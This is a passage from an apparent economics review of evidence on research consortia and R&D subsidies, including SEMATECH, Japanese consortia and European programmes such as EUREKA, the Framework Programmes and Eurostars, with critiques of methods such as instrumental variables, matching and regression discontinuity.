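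The studies also measured research spending differently. The SEMATECH studies divided it by sales, while Branstetter and Sakakibara looked at the amount spent, after accounting for the firm's capital stock. When sales grow quickly, the first measure can fall while the second rises.

Japanese consortia were also much smaller than SEMATECH relative to their members. The average consortium in the 2002 data had a total budget of about 9.6 billion yen, or roughly 105 million yen per member per year over seven years and 13 members. Most cost less, because a few giant projects raise the average. For a hypothetical electronics company with an annual research budget of 50 billion yen, a contribution of 105 million yen is about 0.2% of that budget, while SEMATECH's dues were up to 4% of research spending for the members in the sample. If the joint work let the company cancel research of its own worth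 three times its contribution, its total research spending, including the contribution, would fall by only about 0.4%, too little for the regressions to detect. Japanese consortia could therefore have eliminated as much duplication per yen as SEMATECH without a visible fall in their members' budgets.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the consortia had different purposes. Sakakibara distinguishes cost-sharing, in which firms split the cost of work they all need, from skill-sharing, in which they learn from partners who know different things. Firms tend to join consortia to share costs when their capabilities are similar and to share skills when their capabilities differ. Many consortia do some of both.

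Sharing costs lets a member cancel work, such as its own test of a machine that all the members want to buy, whereas sharing skills tends to create work. Suppose an engine maker learns from a ceramics company that a new material can withstand extreme heat. The engine maker had no ceramics research to cancel, and it now has a reason to pay to design an engine that uses the material. Japanese companies in consortia usually set up groups in their own laboratories to absorb the results. Sakakibara found that members spent more on research when their partners had different technical knowledge and were in different businesses.

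SEMATECH's members all made chips, and it originally planned to test machines and manufacturing methods that they all needed. The VLSI project, which helped inspire SEMATECH, also brought rival chip makers together to work on common problems. In this respect, the VLSI project was more like SEMATECH than like the mixed consortia that Japanese ministries favoured in the 1980s. Most of the evidence that members' spending rose comes from those mixed consortia.

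## Do consortia cause the gains, or do stronger firms join them? Evidence from Europe

Members of a consortium may do better than other firms even if the consortium does nothing for them, because the qualities a firm needs to join also help it succeed. It needs an idea worth researching, staff who can work on it and enough money to pay its share. It must also persuade partners to work with it, who have good reason to avoid weak firms. If the group applies for public funding, officials then choose the proposals they think are most likely to succeed.

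This selection can be thorough, as in Eurostars, a European programme for small firms that do research. *The long-term effects of R&D subsidies on firm performance* (Svensson, Reshid and Steinbach, 2022) describes how officials check applicants' solvency, liquidity and profitability. Experts then score each proposal on the quality of the partners, the size of the market and the realism of the plans for selling the product. Firms picked this way should succeed even if the grants achieve nothing.

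Firm fixed effects only partly solve the problem, because a firm usually applies when it has a promising new idea, and that idea might have raised its sales without any help. The same doubt applies to the results for the six SEMATECH members in Irwin and Klenow's sample and to the gain of about 5% that survived the strictest Japanese test.

European participants differ from other firms. Aguiar and Gagnepain (2017), in *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance*, compared firms that were about to join a European Union programme with others in a database of Europe's largest companies. In 1999 the future participants averaged 8,135 employees and the others 377. A few very large firms raise the participants' average, but participants were generally larger even so.

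Selection can also make joint research look worse than it is. In the late 1980s, the Norwegian government supported large information technology firms that were in serious trouble. Comparing them with healthy firms would have made the support look harmful. Whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the benefits therefore depends on how the programme chose its participants.

### EUREKA and the Framework Programmes

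Two large European schemes have supported joint research since the mid-1980s. Eighteen countries and the European Commission set up EUREKA in 1985. Firms propose and define their own projects, and funding is decentralised. Most projects are fairly close to producing something the firms can sell.

The Framework Programmes, which began in 1984, are the European Union's main source of funding for joint research. The Commission publishes calls that set out the objectives and does not accept unsolicited proposals. It reimburses a set percentage of the costs. Partners must come from at least two countries and share all their research with each other. Universities and research institutes played a large role in the early programmes, and much of the work was five to ten years from commercial use.

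*Research Joint Ventures and Firm Level Performance* (Benfratello and Sembenelli, 2002) compared the two schemes using data for 1992 to 1996. Participation in EUREKA was associated with higher labour productivity (output per worker) and a higher price-cost margin (the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it). Firms in the third and fourth Framework Programmes showed no clear pattern. The earlier working paper (Benfratello and Sembenelli, 2000) also reported higher total factor productivity for EUREKA firms. This measure accounts for capital as well as labour, so a firm cannot raise it just by buying more machines. The published summary mentions only labour productivity and margins.

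Benfratello and Sembenelli attribute the difference to the design of the schemes, since firms that define their own projects choose work with commercial value. But selection would produce the same result. A firm with a nearly finished product and likely buyers in mind has a reason to propose a EUREKA project, and its productivity would probably have risen without one, whereas a firm that answers a Commission call about a technology ten years from the market can expect no such sales soon. Five years of data are also too few to judge the Framework Programmes, whose benefits might have appeared only after 1996.

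Sissoko's preliminary study of French EUREKA participants, *R&D Subsidies and Firm-Level Exports*, found that their exports rose towards the end of the four-year subsidy period, and rose more for firms that had been less productive at the start. If EUREKA had simply attracted strong exporters, they would have exported more from the beginning. However, a firm that joins with a product three years from launch will also export more three years later, whether or not EUREKA helps it.

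Framework projects may have helped firms in ways that take longer to affect productivity. Barajas, Huergo and Moreno studied Spanish manufacturers between 1995 and 2005. According to Aguiar and Gagnepain's summary of the study, participation had no direct effect on labour productivity but improved firms' technological capabilities, which in turn raised productivity. The programme produced this indirect gain only if both links are causal. Well-managed firms could be better at winning projects, building up technology and using their workers, which would produce both correlations even if the programme had no effect.

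### Using the available funding as an instrument

Aguiar and Gagnepain tried to solve the selection problem with an instrumental variable. They studied the information technology part of the Fifth Framework Programme, which ran from 1998 to 2002. This part had a budget of €3.6 billion, and companies led many of its projects, so Aguiar and Gagnepain expected it to affect performance sooner than earlier programmes had. Their final sample has 379 participants in 315 projects. The average project had about nine partners, lasted 27 months and cost €3.0 million, of which the EU paid €1.6 million.

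The instrument is the EU funding available to firms in each industry. More funding gives a firm more reason to apply and makes the Commission more likely to accept its proposal. If funding is related to productivity only through participation, any productivity difference between well-funded and poorly funded industries must come from the additional participation.

For example, suppose that 10% of firms participate in a well-funded industry and 5% in an otherwise identical industry with less funding. Average productivity is later 2% higher in the first industry. Since only an extra 5% of firms participated, each of them must have become about 40% more productive to raise the average by 2%. This estimate applies only to firms that joined because of the extra funding, not to those that would have joined anyway.

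Aguiar and Gagnepain used data for 1997 to 1999 to estimate how a firm's probability of joining a consortium depended on funding, firm size, capital, market share and other characteristics. They then applied the estimated equation to later years and used the predicted probability as the instrument when comparing firms' performance from 2000 to 2006.

Aguiar and Gagnepain report that participation raised labour productivity by at least 44.4%. The coefficients in their main results, 0.440 and 0.505 on a logarithmic scale, imply larger gains of 55% and 66% by the conversion they give. The lower coefficient has a standard error of 0.157, so the plausible range for that gain runs from 14% to 111%. A regression without the instrument gives a gain of only 19%.

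The estimated effect on profit margins is slightly negative, at −2.0 percentage points, and not statistically significant.

#### Is the instrument valid?

The instrument clearly predicts participation, unlike the one Irwin and Klenow tried for SEMATECH. It is much less clear that funding affects productivity only through participation.

Aguiar and Gagnepain argue that the Commission did not direct money towards productive industries. The Fifth Framework Programme funded research to meet social and economic needs, such as better traffic information or safe electronic payment, and the commissioner in charge described this as a move away from research on performance for its own sake. They also plotted each industry's productivity before the programme against the funding it received and found no systematic relationship.

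This is useful evidence about the starting point, but the instrument can also fail if well-funded industries improved faster afterwards for other reasons. The regressions account for differences between broad industry groups, but funding varies between much narrower industries. Makers of telephone equipment and television sets are in the same broad group, so a boom in only one of those markets could distort the estimate. Even a small difference caused by something other than funding can change the estimate a lot. In the invented example, if half of the 2% difference between the industries had another cause, the true effect would be 20% instead of 40%.

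Another problem is that Aguiar and Gagnepain's measure of available funding is partly a result of participation, when it should be only a cause. They could not observe how much money the Commission set aside for each industry, so they added up the grants to all projects with at least one participant from that industry. An industry whose firms write excellent proposals therefore appears to have had more money available. If an industry has only one participant, its recorded funding exists entirely because that firm joined.

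#### Is a gain of 55% credible?

The effect is hard to believe given the size of the projects. For a firm with 500 employees who each add €35,000 of value a year, a 55% gain would be worth almost €10 million every year. That is more than three times what all nine partners together spent on an average project.

The gain is even harder to accept because profit margins stayed flat. Suppose the same firm has sales of €100,000 per employee, pays each €30,000 and makes a profit of €5,000 per employee, or 5% of sales. If value added per employee rises by 55% and wages do not change, profit rises to about €24,000 per employee and the margin to at least 15%. To keep the margin at 5%, nearly all the benefit would have to go to higher wages or the cost of new equipment. Some of it might, but it would be surprising if almost none reached the owners.

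Aguiar and Gagnepain attribute the large estimate to the kind of firm it describes. In their view, firms that join only because more money is available tend to be less productive and have a lot to learn. As they expected, the effect shrank and could even disappear when they removed the less productive participants from the sample. The firms that extra money brought in seem to have been weaker than average, contrary to the sceptical view that stronger firms join.

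They also tried difference-in-differences, which showed no significant effect on productivity or margins. Few participants appear in the data both before and during their project, so this test may have missed a modest gain, but it suggests that the average participant gained far less than 55%.

The estimates changed substantially between versions of the paper, which is another reason for caution. Aguiar and Gagnepain (2013) estimated an average productivity gain of 25% to 34%. Their headline result, a gain of at least 35% in productivity and up to 8 percentage points in profit margin, applied only to large projects. Small projects appeared to reduce margins by up to 6 percentage points, which is odd because firms join voluntarily. In the 2017 version, the average productivity gain is about twice as large and the effect on margins has disappeared.

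Aguiar and Gagnepain studied the same programme with the same instrument in both versions. One important difference is that in 2013 they replaced actual participation with the predicted probability of joining, whereas in 2017 they used that probability as an instrument for participation. The results depend too much on the method to show how large the effect is. At most, they suggest that some less productive firms gained from taking part.

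### Consortia that narrowly missed funding

A more convincing comparison is between consortia that won a grant and similar ones that applied and failed, because both groups had an idea, partners and a wish to work together. The winners may still have had better proposals, but some funding rules separate applicants for reasons that have little to do with quality.

Eurostars has such a rule, called a virtual common pot, under which each country pays only for its own participants. Suppose a consortium of Spanish and German firms ranks 30th, and one of Danish and German firms ranks 35th. If Spain has spent its budget and Denmark has not, only the lower-ranked consortium gets a grant.

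Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2019), in *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, used this accident of national budgets to isolate the effect of the grants. They found no average effect on job creation or sales growth, although high-quality projects benefited. They estimate that the programme would have created 53% more jobs and 48% more sales if the countries had pooled their money and funded the best projects wherever they were. An earlier version, *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*, had reported a large positive effect on jobs, so this result also changed between drafts.

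Svensson and colleagues studied Swedish applicants to the same programme with a different method. A panel of experts scores each finalist out of 600, and a proposal needs at least 402 to qualify. Sweden then funds the qualifying projects from the highest score down until its money runs out. The lowest score that won a grant varied between 402 and 454, depending on the budget and the competition. If the cut-off in one round was 428, a project with 430 points received money and one with 425 did not, even though the two were almost equally good.

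This method, called regression discontinuity, treats applicants on either side of a cut-off as if chance had separated them. The assumption is reasonable here because neither the firms nor the panel knew in advance where the cut-off would be. Svensson and colleagues found that the grants raised firms' turnover and employment, including the number of scientific and technical workers, and made them more likely to export. The effects on turnover, employment and exports lasted more than seven years after the project ended. They were stronger for small and young firms, which tend to have more trouble raising money.

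A practical weakness of the method is that few applicants score within a point or two of the cut-off, so Svensson and colleagues also had to use firms further away and adjust for the difference in their scores. If the adjustment is wrong, the estimate will still include some of the advantage of better proposals. They got similar results with other versions of the analysis, which makes a large error less likely.

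The two Eurostars studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Hünermund and Czarnitzki found gains for good projects, and the Swedish projects near the cut-off may have been better than the average project in their comparison. Svensson and colleagues also followed some firms for up to 12 years, long enough for a new product to reach the market and sell. Either way, the studies are evidence that the grants help some firms, but not that they help every firm that receives one.

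Poland's In-Tech programme, which gives grants to consortia of firms and research organisations, also has a score threshold. *Can Grants to Consortia Spur Innovation and Science-Industry Collaboration* (Bruhn and McKenzie, 2019) covers 158 funded applications and 301 unfunded ones. A grant made a consortium almost 60 percentage points more likely to complete its project. Bruhn and McKenzie also found more collaboration between firms and scientists, more project-related patents and publications, and early signs of more product sales.

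Most of the unfunded Polish projects were not completed, which contradicts the simplest version of the sceptical view, that good firms would have done the same research anyway. But this doesn't show whether firms innovate less overall without the funding. A rejected firm may have moved its engineers to another product and patented that instead, and a study that counts only patents related to the original proposal would miss it.

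Chai and Shih's *From Bench to Product* makes a similar comparison among partnerships between companies and universities that applied to the Danish National Advanced Technology Foundation, which ranks its applicants. Companies that won funding obtained more patents than similarly ranked companies that did not. In a later analysis of 101 grants, the gain appeared only for young firms and large projects.

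These comparisons make it unlikely that selection explains all of the gains, at least for small and young firms. But they all measure what happens when a consortium receives a grant, so they don't separate the effect of the money from the effect of cooperation.

### Separating the subsidy from the collaboration

Firms in funded and unfunded consortia all wanted to collaborate, but comparing them isolates the effect of the money only if the unfunded consortia did the same joint research at their own expense. The Polish results suggest that most do not. When a rejected consortium gives up, its members lose both the money and the collaboration, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two. Aguiar and Gagnepain acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

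Money can help firms without any collaboration. Howell (2017), whose work Svensson and colleagues review, studied U.S. Department of Energy grants to small businesses. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital and greatly increased its patents and revenue. Howell concluded that firms benefited because they used the money to build prototypes, not because the grants signaled their quality to investors. The gains among Swedish Eurostars firms could therefore have come mostly from the money.

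Separating the effects of collaboration and subsidies requires data on firms that collaborate without a subsidy and firms that receive a subsidy without collaborating. Czarnitzki, Ebersberger and Fier, in *The Relationship between R&D Collaboration, Subsidies and Patenting Activity*, had data on both from surveys of innovative firms in Germany and Finland covering 1994 to 1996 and 1998 to 2000. In Finland, 62% of the firms took part in joint research and 48% received subsidies, compared with 34% and 24% in Germany.

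They used a method called matching. For each firm that collaborated, for example, they found the two most similar firms in the same industry that neither collaborated nor received a subsidy, and compared the results. They judged similarity by how likely each firm was to collaborate and to receive a subsidy, given characteristics such as its size, past patents, exports and whether it had a research department.

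Matching shows how much of an apparent benefit can come from selection. In Germany, 66% of the firms that collaborated without a subsidy had recently applied for a patent, against 37% of those that did neither. When Czarnitzki and colleagues compared the collaborating firms with similar ones, this gap fell from 29 percentage points to 10, so about two thirds of it reflected existing differences between the firms. In Finland the gap fell only from 14 points to 11.

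The table gives their main estimates in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Firms with | Compared with similar firms with | Research intensity, Germany | Research intensity, Finland | Chance of patenting, Germany | Chance of patenting, Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration only | Neither | 0.8* | 1.7* | 10* | 11* |
| Subsidy only | Neither | 0.3 | 5.8* | 9 | 14* |
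| Both | Subsidy only | 1.9* | 1.7 | −2 | 18* |
| Both | Collaboration only | 2.2* | 4.1* | 3 | 14* |

The top row comes closest to showing the effect of collaboration alone. In both countries, firms that collaborated without a subsidy spent more on research and were about 10 percentage points more likely to apply for a patent. If the firms had collaborated only to avoid duplicating work, their spending should have fallen.

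The third row shows what collaboration adds when firms already have a subsidy. In Finland, it made them 18 percentage points more likely to patent, with no clear change in spending. In Germany, subsidized firms that also collaborated spent more on research but were no more likely to patent. The reason for this difference is unclear. Chance may explain part of it, because the German groups were small, with only 105 firms that received a subsidy without collaborating.

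If firms included the grant itself in the research spending they reported, some of the increase attributed to subsidies is automatic. The patent results do not have this problem, and there subsidies made a clear difference only in Finland.

The estimates also allow a rough test of the theoretical argument that subsidies and joint research work better together than separately. In Finland, collaboration alone raised the chance of patenting by 11 percentage points and a subsidy alone by 14. Firms with both were 28 points more likely to patent than similar firms with neither, which is roughly the 25 points one would expect if the two effects simply added up. In Germany the separate effects add up to about 20 points, but firms with both gained only 11, which suggests that the effects overlap. The test is rough because each estimate describes a different group of firms, but it gives little support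 to the argument.

Matching can only account for what the surveys recorded. Two firms may have the same size, exports and patent history, but only one may have a good new idea. That firm is more likely to look for partners, so some of the remaining 10 points may reflect selection. Czarnitzki and colleagues had too few repeated observations of the same firms to check whether those that collaborated were already improving faster.

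Czarnitzki and colleagues also count any active joint research as collaboration, not only research consortia. The firms mostly worked with customers, suppliers and universities, and too few worked with competitors to be analysed separately. The estimates are therefore a weak guide to the effects of a consortium of rivals such as SEMATECH.

#### When the firms receive no cash

The Danish Innovation Consortia scheme offers another way to separate the effect of collaboration from the effect of funding. It began in 1995 and brought together a public research institution and two to five companies. According to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate innovation*, the government reimbursed the research institutions for their costs. The companies still benefited from working with subsidised scientists, but any gain is less likely to come from extra money in their own research budgets.

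In *Long-run effects of public–private research joint ventures*, Kaiser and Kuhn (2012) matched participating firms with similar non-participants and compared how the two groups changed. Patent applications rose as soon as firms joined and stayed higher for three years, while employment began to rise after a year. Firms that had applied for patents before joining accounted for most of these gains, and their employment was 15.6% higher after four years. Large firms, which were especially likely to take part, showed no significant benefit.

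Kaiser and Kuhn found no significant effect on value added or labour productivity, so it is unclear whether the additional employees and patents made the companies produce more. A later evaluation of Danish support programmes, *The Short-run Impact on Total Factor Productivity Growth*, found a significant effect of the consortia on productivity growth only in an alternative version of its analysis.

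Temporary differences between the firms could still explain the rise in patents and employment. Firms with a history of patents may have joined when they had a new discovery to develop. That would fit an immediate rise in applications, before much joint research could have produced results. What Works Growth rated the study's method 3 out of 5 because it could not account for unobserved differences such as motivation.

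Only a lottery would fully remove such differences, and researchers have run a few for smaller schemes. Svensson and colleagues describe two trials of innovation vouchers, which give small firms money to work with universities or other experts. In a trial by Cornet and colleagues (2006), about 80% of the collaborations between small firms and research organisations would not have happened without the voucher.

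In the other trial, by Kleine and colleagues (2022) in the United Kingdom, vouchers helped firms develop products, improve internal processes and protect their inventions, but many of these effects had disappeared within two years. This is weak evidence of how long the benefits of a Eurostars project should last, because a voucher pays for a brief piece of work with an outside expert, while Eurostars partners spend up to three years developing something together.

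## Which consortia do better

In the strictest comparison, Japanese consortia raised their members' patents by about 5% on average, but the consortia varied widely. Their total budgets ranged from 131 million to 265 billion yen. Some brought together firms that sold many of the same products, while others had members that did not compete in any market. If some designs work much better than others, a government can learn little from the average about whether to sponsor a particular consortium.

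In the second half of their 2002 paper, Branstetter and Sakakibara tested the two predictions they had drawn from Katz's model, that consortia do better when members can learn more from each other and worse when members compete more. They also used a survey of research managers to examine how basic the research was, how centrally the consortium was managed and how many industries took part.

### Measuring how close members are

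Branstetter and Sakakibara assumed that firms learn most from partners who work on the same technologies. They measured this technological proximity by comparing firms' patents, with an index that the economist Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986. Suppose three invented firms hold these patents:

| Firm | Lasers | Circuits | Ceramics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 0 |

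Multiplying A's and B's patent counts in each field and adding the results gives 30 × 0 + 40 × 30 + 0 × 40 = 1,200. Squaring each firm's own counts and adding them gives 2,500 for both firms. The index is 1,200 divided by the square root of 2,500 × 2,500, or 0.48. A and C score exactly 1 because their patents are spread across fields in the same proportions, even though C has twice as many. B and C also score 0.48.

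The consortium's technological proximity is the average over all pairs, here 0.65. Each firm also has its own average proximity to its partners, which is 0.74 for A and 0.48 for B. The Japanese consortia averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0 to 0.98. One weakness of the index is that a laser specialist and a ceramics specialist score 0 even if their skills complement each other perfectly.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured product-market proximity using a market research firm's records of the leading sellers in 591 product markets. They counted the markets in which two members both sold and divided by the number in which the first member sold. If a small firm sells in four markets and shares two of them with an electronics giant that sells in 50, the small firm's proximity to the giant is 2/4 = 0.5, while the giant's proximity to the small firm is 2/50 = 0.04. They made the measure asymmetric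 because the giant is a major competitor for the small firm, which is only a minor competitor for the giant. The average proximity across consortia was 0.17.

### The same firm in different consortia

If consortia with similar members obtain more patents, the reason may be that better firms join them. Japanese data help to test this because many firms belonged to several consortia. Suppose a firm has a proximity to its partners of 0.3 in one consortium and 0.6 in another, and its patents rise by 10% in the field targeted by the first and by 20% in the field targeted by the second. The firm's general ability cannot explain the difference, because it is the same firm in both. Including a firm fixed effect in the regression makes this comparison within each firm.

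The two consortia may still differ in other ways, such as how good their directors are or how promising their fields are. A consortium fixed effect removes these differences by comparing members of the same consortium, such as A and B in the example. With both kinds of fixed effect, the regression tests whether a firm does unusually well, by its own standards and its partners', when its partners' technology is close to its own. Branstetter and Sakakibara had the necessary data for 1,086 of their 1,910 firm-consortium pairs.

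### Similar technology, different products

The table gives the estimated effects on members' patents in the targeted field, on a logarithmic scale, with standard errors in brackets. The patent counts cover up to 15 years from the consortium's start.

| Comparison | Technological proximity | Product-market proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole consortia, no fixed effects | 0.95 (0.26) | −0.63 (0.32) |
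| Firm effects, Japanese patents | 0.47 (0.19) | −0.22 (0.27) |
| Firm effects, change in U.S. patents | 0.64 (0.11) | −0.47 (0.16) |
| Firm and consortium effects, U.S. patents | 1.09 (0.32) | −0.46 (0.32) |
| Firm effects, consortia in the survey | 1.26 to 1.56 (about 0.35) | 0.19 to 0.69 (about 0.50) |

Technological proximity has a positive and significant effect in every row. In the first four rows, an increase of 0.2, about one standard deviation, is associated with 10% to 24% more patents.

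This is surprisingly large next to an average gain of 5%. Taken literally, it implies that consortia with fairly dissimilar members reduced their members' patents. More likely, part of the estimate reflects specialization rather than learning. A firm whose patents resemble its partners' is often a specialist in the field the consortium targets, and specialists may have been expanding in that field anyway. Firm fixed effects do not correct for this, because the same firm is a specialist in some consortia's fields and not in others. The regressions control for a firm's earlier patents in the field but not for growth already under way.

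The evidence on competition is weaker. Adding consortium effects barely changes the estimate for U.S. patents, from −0.47 to −0.46, but doubles the standard error, so the estimate is no longer statistically significant. For Japanese patents, the same test gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero, and in the smaller survey sample the estimate becomes positive. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that they may have measured competition less accurately than technology. Rivalry between members probably does some harm, but these data are not enough to determine how much.

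If both effects are real, the best partners use similar technology in different products, as when one firm puts lasers in printers and another puts them in surgical instruments.

Sakakibara and Branstetter found that technological proximity was also associated with more patents in American consortia funded by the Advanced Technology Program. They suggested that the programme calculate applicants' technological proximity to help choose between proposals. Few of those consortia brought together makers of rival products, so they are a poor test of the effect of competition.

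*The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) uses a 2004 survey of 397 participants in 142 joint ventures partly funded by the US government. Revenue from new products had reached only 9% of the project budgets, and future revenue would have to be about 13 times as large as revenue to date for the firms and the government to recover their costs. Adams and Link attribute these poor results to rivalry, because too many partners were potential competitors who shared research but then developed products separately and took sales from each other. They expect ventures between suppliers and their customers to do better.

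The survey gives good evidence that revenue was low, but weaker evidence of why. Few participants named a competitor as their most important partner, so the explanation depends on partners becoming competitors later. Revenue could also be low because early-stage research often fails to produce a successful product, whoever does it.

### Basic research and management

Of the traits in the managers' survey, only a focus on basic research has a consistent effect. Each additional point on an index of how basic the research was raises patents by 71% to 83% (0.53 to 0.60 in logarithms). Most consortia were less than a point apart, and a difference of one standard deviation goes with 33% to 38% more patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara consider this consistent with theory, since rivals have less to fear from sharing research that is far from any product.

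But besides how basic the research was, the index includes managers' answers about how ambitious the goal was and how developed the industry was. Patents tend to multiply in a young industry with or without a consortium. The managers also answered when their projects had ended or nearly ended, so they may have remembered a successful project as a more ambitious one. Branstetter and Sakakibara could not apply their strictest test to the index, because a consortium fixed effect would absorb it.

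Basic research may also look worse if the aim is to sell products. *Governance and Performance of Publicly Funded R&D Consortia* (Okamuro and Nishimura, 2015) reports a survey of 315 firms in a later Japanese programme that paired companies with universities and public institutes. Basic research projects were about 15 percentage points less likely than development projects to have produced something commercial by the time of the survey. The projects had ended at most a few years earlier, so the finding is compatible with basic research producing more patents over 15 years.

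Centralised management has no clear effect in the Japanese data. Branstetter and Sakakibara's index covers whether the consortium had a central laboratory, how often researchers from different companies met and how tightly administrators controlled the work. Controlling for the other traits, an additional point on the index has an estimated effect of 0.09 (standard error 0.10), with a plausible range from 10% fewer patents to 33% more. Central laboratories like the VLSI project's could therefore still be quite valuable.

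Okamuro and Nishimura found some signs that leadership matters. Projects led by a company were 14 percentage points more likely to produce something commercial than those led by a university or public institute, although this result was no longer significant when they kept only one reply per project. They also report that strict midterm reviews helped. But firms that rated the midterm review as strict tended to rate the monitoring of progress as lax, with a correlation of −0.66. This odd pattern suggests that one of the scales may be reversed, in which case the finding about strict reviews would be reversed too.

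### Money or design

Branstetter and Sakakibara found that a consortium's budget had little effect on its members' patents. In the regressions with firm effects, doubling a firm's share of the budget was associated with only 0.2% to 2% more patents. They conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. They argue that extra funding will not help much if the members have little to learn from each other, compete in the same markets and lack experience in the field.

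They offer another explanation, which is that they measured research spending badly. They usually had to assume that members spent equal shares of a consortium's budget, spread evenly over the years. Suppose ten members spend 1 billion yen in total. One spends 550 million and obtains most of the patents, while the other nine spend 50 million each. If the data show 100 million for every firm, spending will appear to make no difference to patents, even though it explains most of them.

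When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared whole consortia, whose total budgets they knew, doubling the budget was associated with about 21% more patents. One would expect this contrast if errors in dividing the budget had hidden its effect. But expensive consortia may also have had broader goals or more members, which would produce more patents even if more money did not help. Adams and Link cite the same 2002 paper as evidence that budgets drive patenting. The claim that design matters more than money is therefore plausible but unproven.

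### Members from different industries

A consortium's membership may also affect how much its members spend on their own research. *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (Sakakibara 1999) compares 155 Japanese firms that had joined one of 73 consortia with 112 similar firms from the same industries that had not. It covers only the first consortium each firm joined and follows the firm's research spending for up to 13 years, from six years before it joined to six years after.

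One of her measures of diversity is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each industry's share of the members. If a consortium's ten members all make electronics, the index is 1 − 1² = 0. If they come equally from five industries, it is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8, the average in her sample.

Sakakibara estimates that joining a consortium drawn from a single industry reduced a firm's research spending by 34%, while joining a fully diverse one raised it by 38%. These figures treat logarithmic coefficients as percentages; the exact equivalents are a fall of 29% and a rise of 46%. She estimates that the average consortium raised spending by 13%, after including a small negative effect of government subsidies. She got similar results when she measured diversity by the differences between members' patents. The published version, *The Diversity of R&D Consortia and Firm Behavior* (Sakakibara 2001), covers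 213 firms and also links diversity to higher spending.

Her distinction between sharing costs and sharing skills would explain the direction of this effect, but the effect is too large to be credible. A 34% fall in spending would take 1.7 billion yen from an annual research budget of 5 billion, about 16 times what an average consortium spent per member each year. Sakakibara suggests that a firm's first consortium has the largest effect, but that hardly explains how such a small project could change a company's whole research budget so much. Moving into new fields may have led firms both to join mixed consortia and to increase their research.

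The 2002 paper offers only weak evidence against her finding. In it, a wider mix of industries was associated with fewer patents, with a coefficient of −0.28 (standard error 0.10) when industry mix was the only survey trait in the regression. The coefficient shrank to −0.14 (standard error 0.14) once the regression included how basic and how centralised the research was. Much of the apparent harm may have come from mixed consortia doing more applied work.

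The two findings could also both be true, because one concerns spending and the other concerns patents for a given amount of spending. An engine maker that has to learn about ceramics from a partner, for example, may at first get fewer patents for its money than if it had worked with another engine maker. If it later uses ceramics in a product outside the consortium's targeted field, the 2002 study would not count the resulting patents. Sakakibara did not examine whether the additional research in diverse consortia was productive, so higher spending alone does not show that they work better.

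### How direct rivals organise joint research

Most data on consortia do not show whether members actually work together. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined the contracts of 142 American ventures that had registered for protection under antitrust law. Nearly half hired an outside organisation to do the research. Only 19 of the 128 with sufficiently complete contracts let scientists move between member firms. In another group of 23, members mostly divided up the work and kept the rights to their own results.

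Outsourcing suits rivals because they can share the cost without opening their laboratories to each other. Majewski measured rivalry by how concentrated members were in the same industries, the reverse of Sakakibara's diversity index. She reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in rivalry raises the probability of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. Rivals were also less likely to exchange scientists.

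However, rivalry seems to increase outsourcing only in small consortia. Majewski's regression includes a term that makes the effect of rivalry shrink as membership grows, and the increase to 72% does not account for this term. In the simplest version of the regression, the increase would be about 15 percentage points with three members and would disappear between seven and eight members. The average venture had about seven companies. The simple correlation between rivalry and outsourcing is only 0.06.

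Rivals that outsource research can still avoid duplicating it, because they pay for the work once and all receive the results. Some rivals work together more closely. SEMATECH's members, for example, lent it their own staff.

Majewski's sample may be unusual too, since only 15% of registered ventures had submitted their contracts.

### How many consortia the findings rest on

The number of firms in these studies can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because every member of a consortium shares the same design:

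| Finding | Consortia | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity and patents (Branstetter and Sakakibara) | About 145 | 1,910 firm-consortium pairs, or 1,086 in the strictest test |
| Basic research, management, industry mix and patents (Branstetter and Sakakibara) | 53 | 531 firm-consortium pairs |
| Diversity and research spending (Sakakibara) | 73, or 55 with patent data | 267 firms, or 213 with patent data |
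| Rivalry and outsourcing (Majewski) | 127 | 127 contracts |

For example, the result for basic research comes from 531 pairs but only 53 consortia, with about ten members each. If one consortium happened to target a field that boomed, all ten of its members would have more patents, and the regression could count this as ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Branstetter and Sakakibara mention no adjustment for this.

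If the unexplained part of members' results had a correlation of 0.2 within each consortium, and each consortium had ten members, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times those from a regression that treated every pair as independent. The effect of basic research would still be significant, but the effect of industry mix would not. With the slightly larger consortia in the main sample, technological proximity would remain significant in the comparison of changes in U.S. patents, but product-market proximity would not.

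## Effects on non-members and on competition

A consortium can help its members without helping society. Members may profit by taking sales from competitors who could not join, or by agreeing to charge customers more. A consortium can also help society more than it helps its members, if competition forces them to pass most of their savings on to customers.

Effects on non-members also distort the estimates for members, because most studies use non-members as the comparison group. Suppose every firm in an industry would have gained 10 patents a year without a consortium. In the first row below, knowledge leaks out and helps non-members. In the second, members take so many sales from non-members that those firms cut their research.

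| | Members' gain in patents | Non-members' gain in patents | Difference-in-differences estimate | True effect on each member | True effect on each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders benefit | 16 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Outsiders suffer | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 |

The second consortium appears to have helped its members three times as much as the first, but it actually helped them only a third as much. If the industry has 10 members and 40 non-members, the first consortium raises the industry's total by 220 patents a year and the second reduces it by 140.

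More elaborate regressions have the same problem. In Irwin and Klenow's work on SEMATECH, the year effects absorb any effect the consortium had on non-members. The direction of that effect is theoretically ambiguous, since a firm whose rivals learn more may do either more research or less.

### Outsiders who gain

Irwin and Klenow point out that SEMATECH's benefits could reach non-members abroad as well as at home, because equipment makers were free to sell to foreign firms and members could form ventures with foreign partners.

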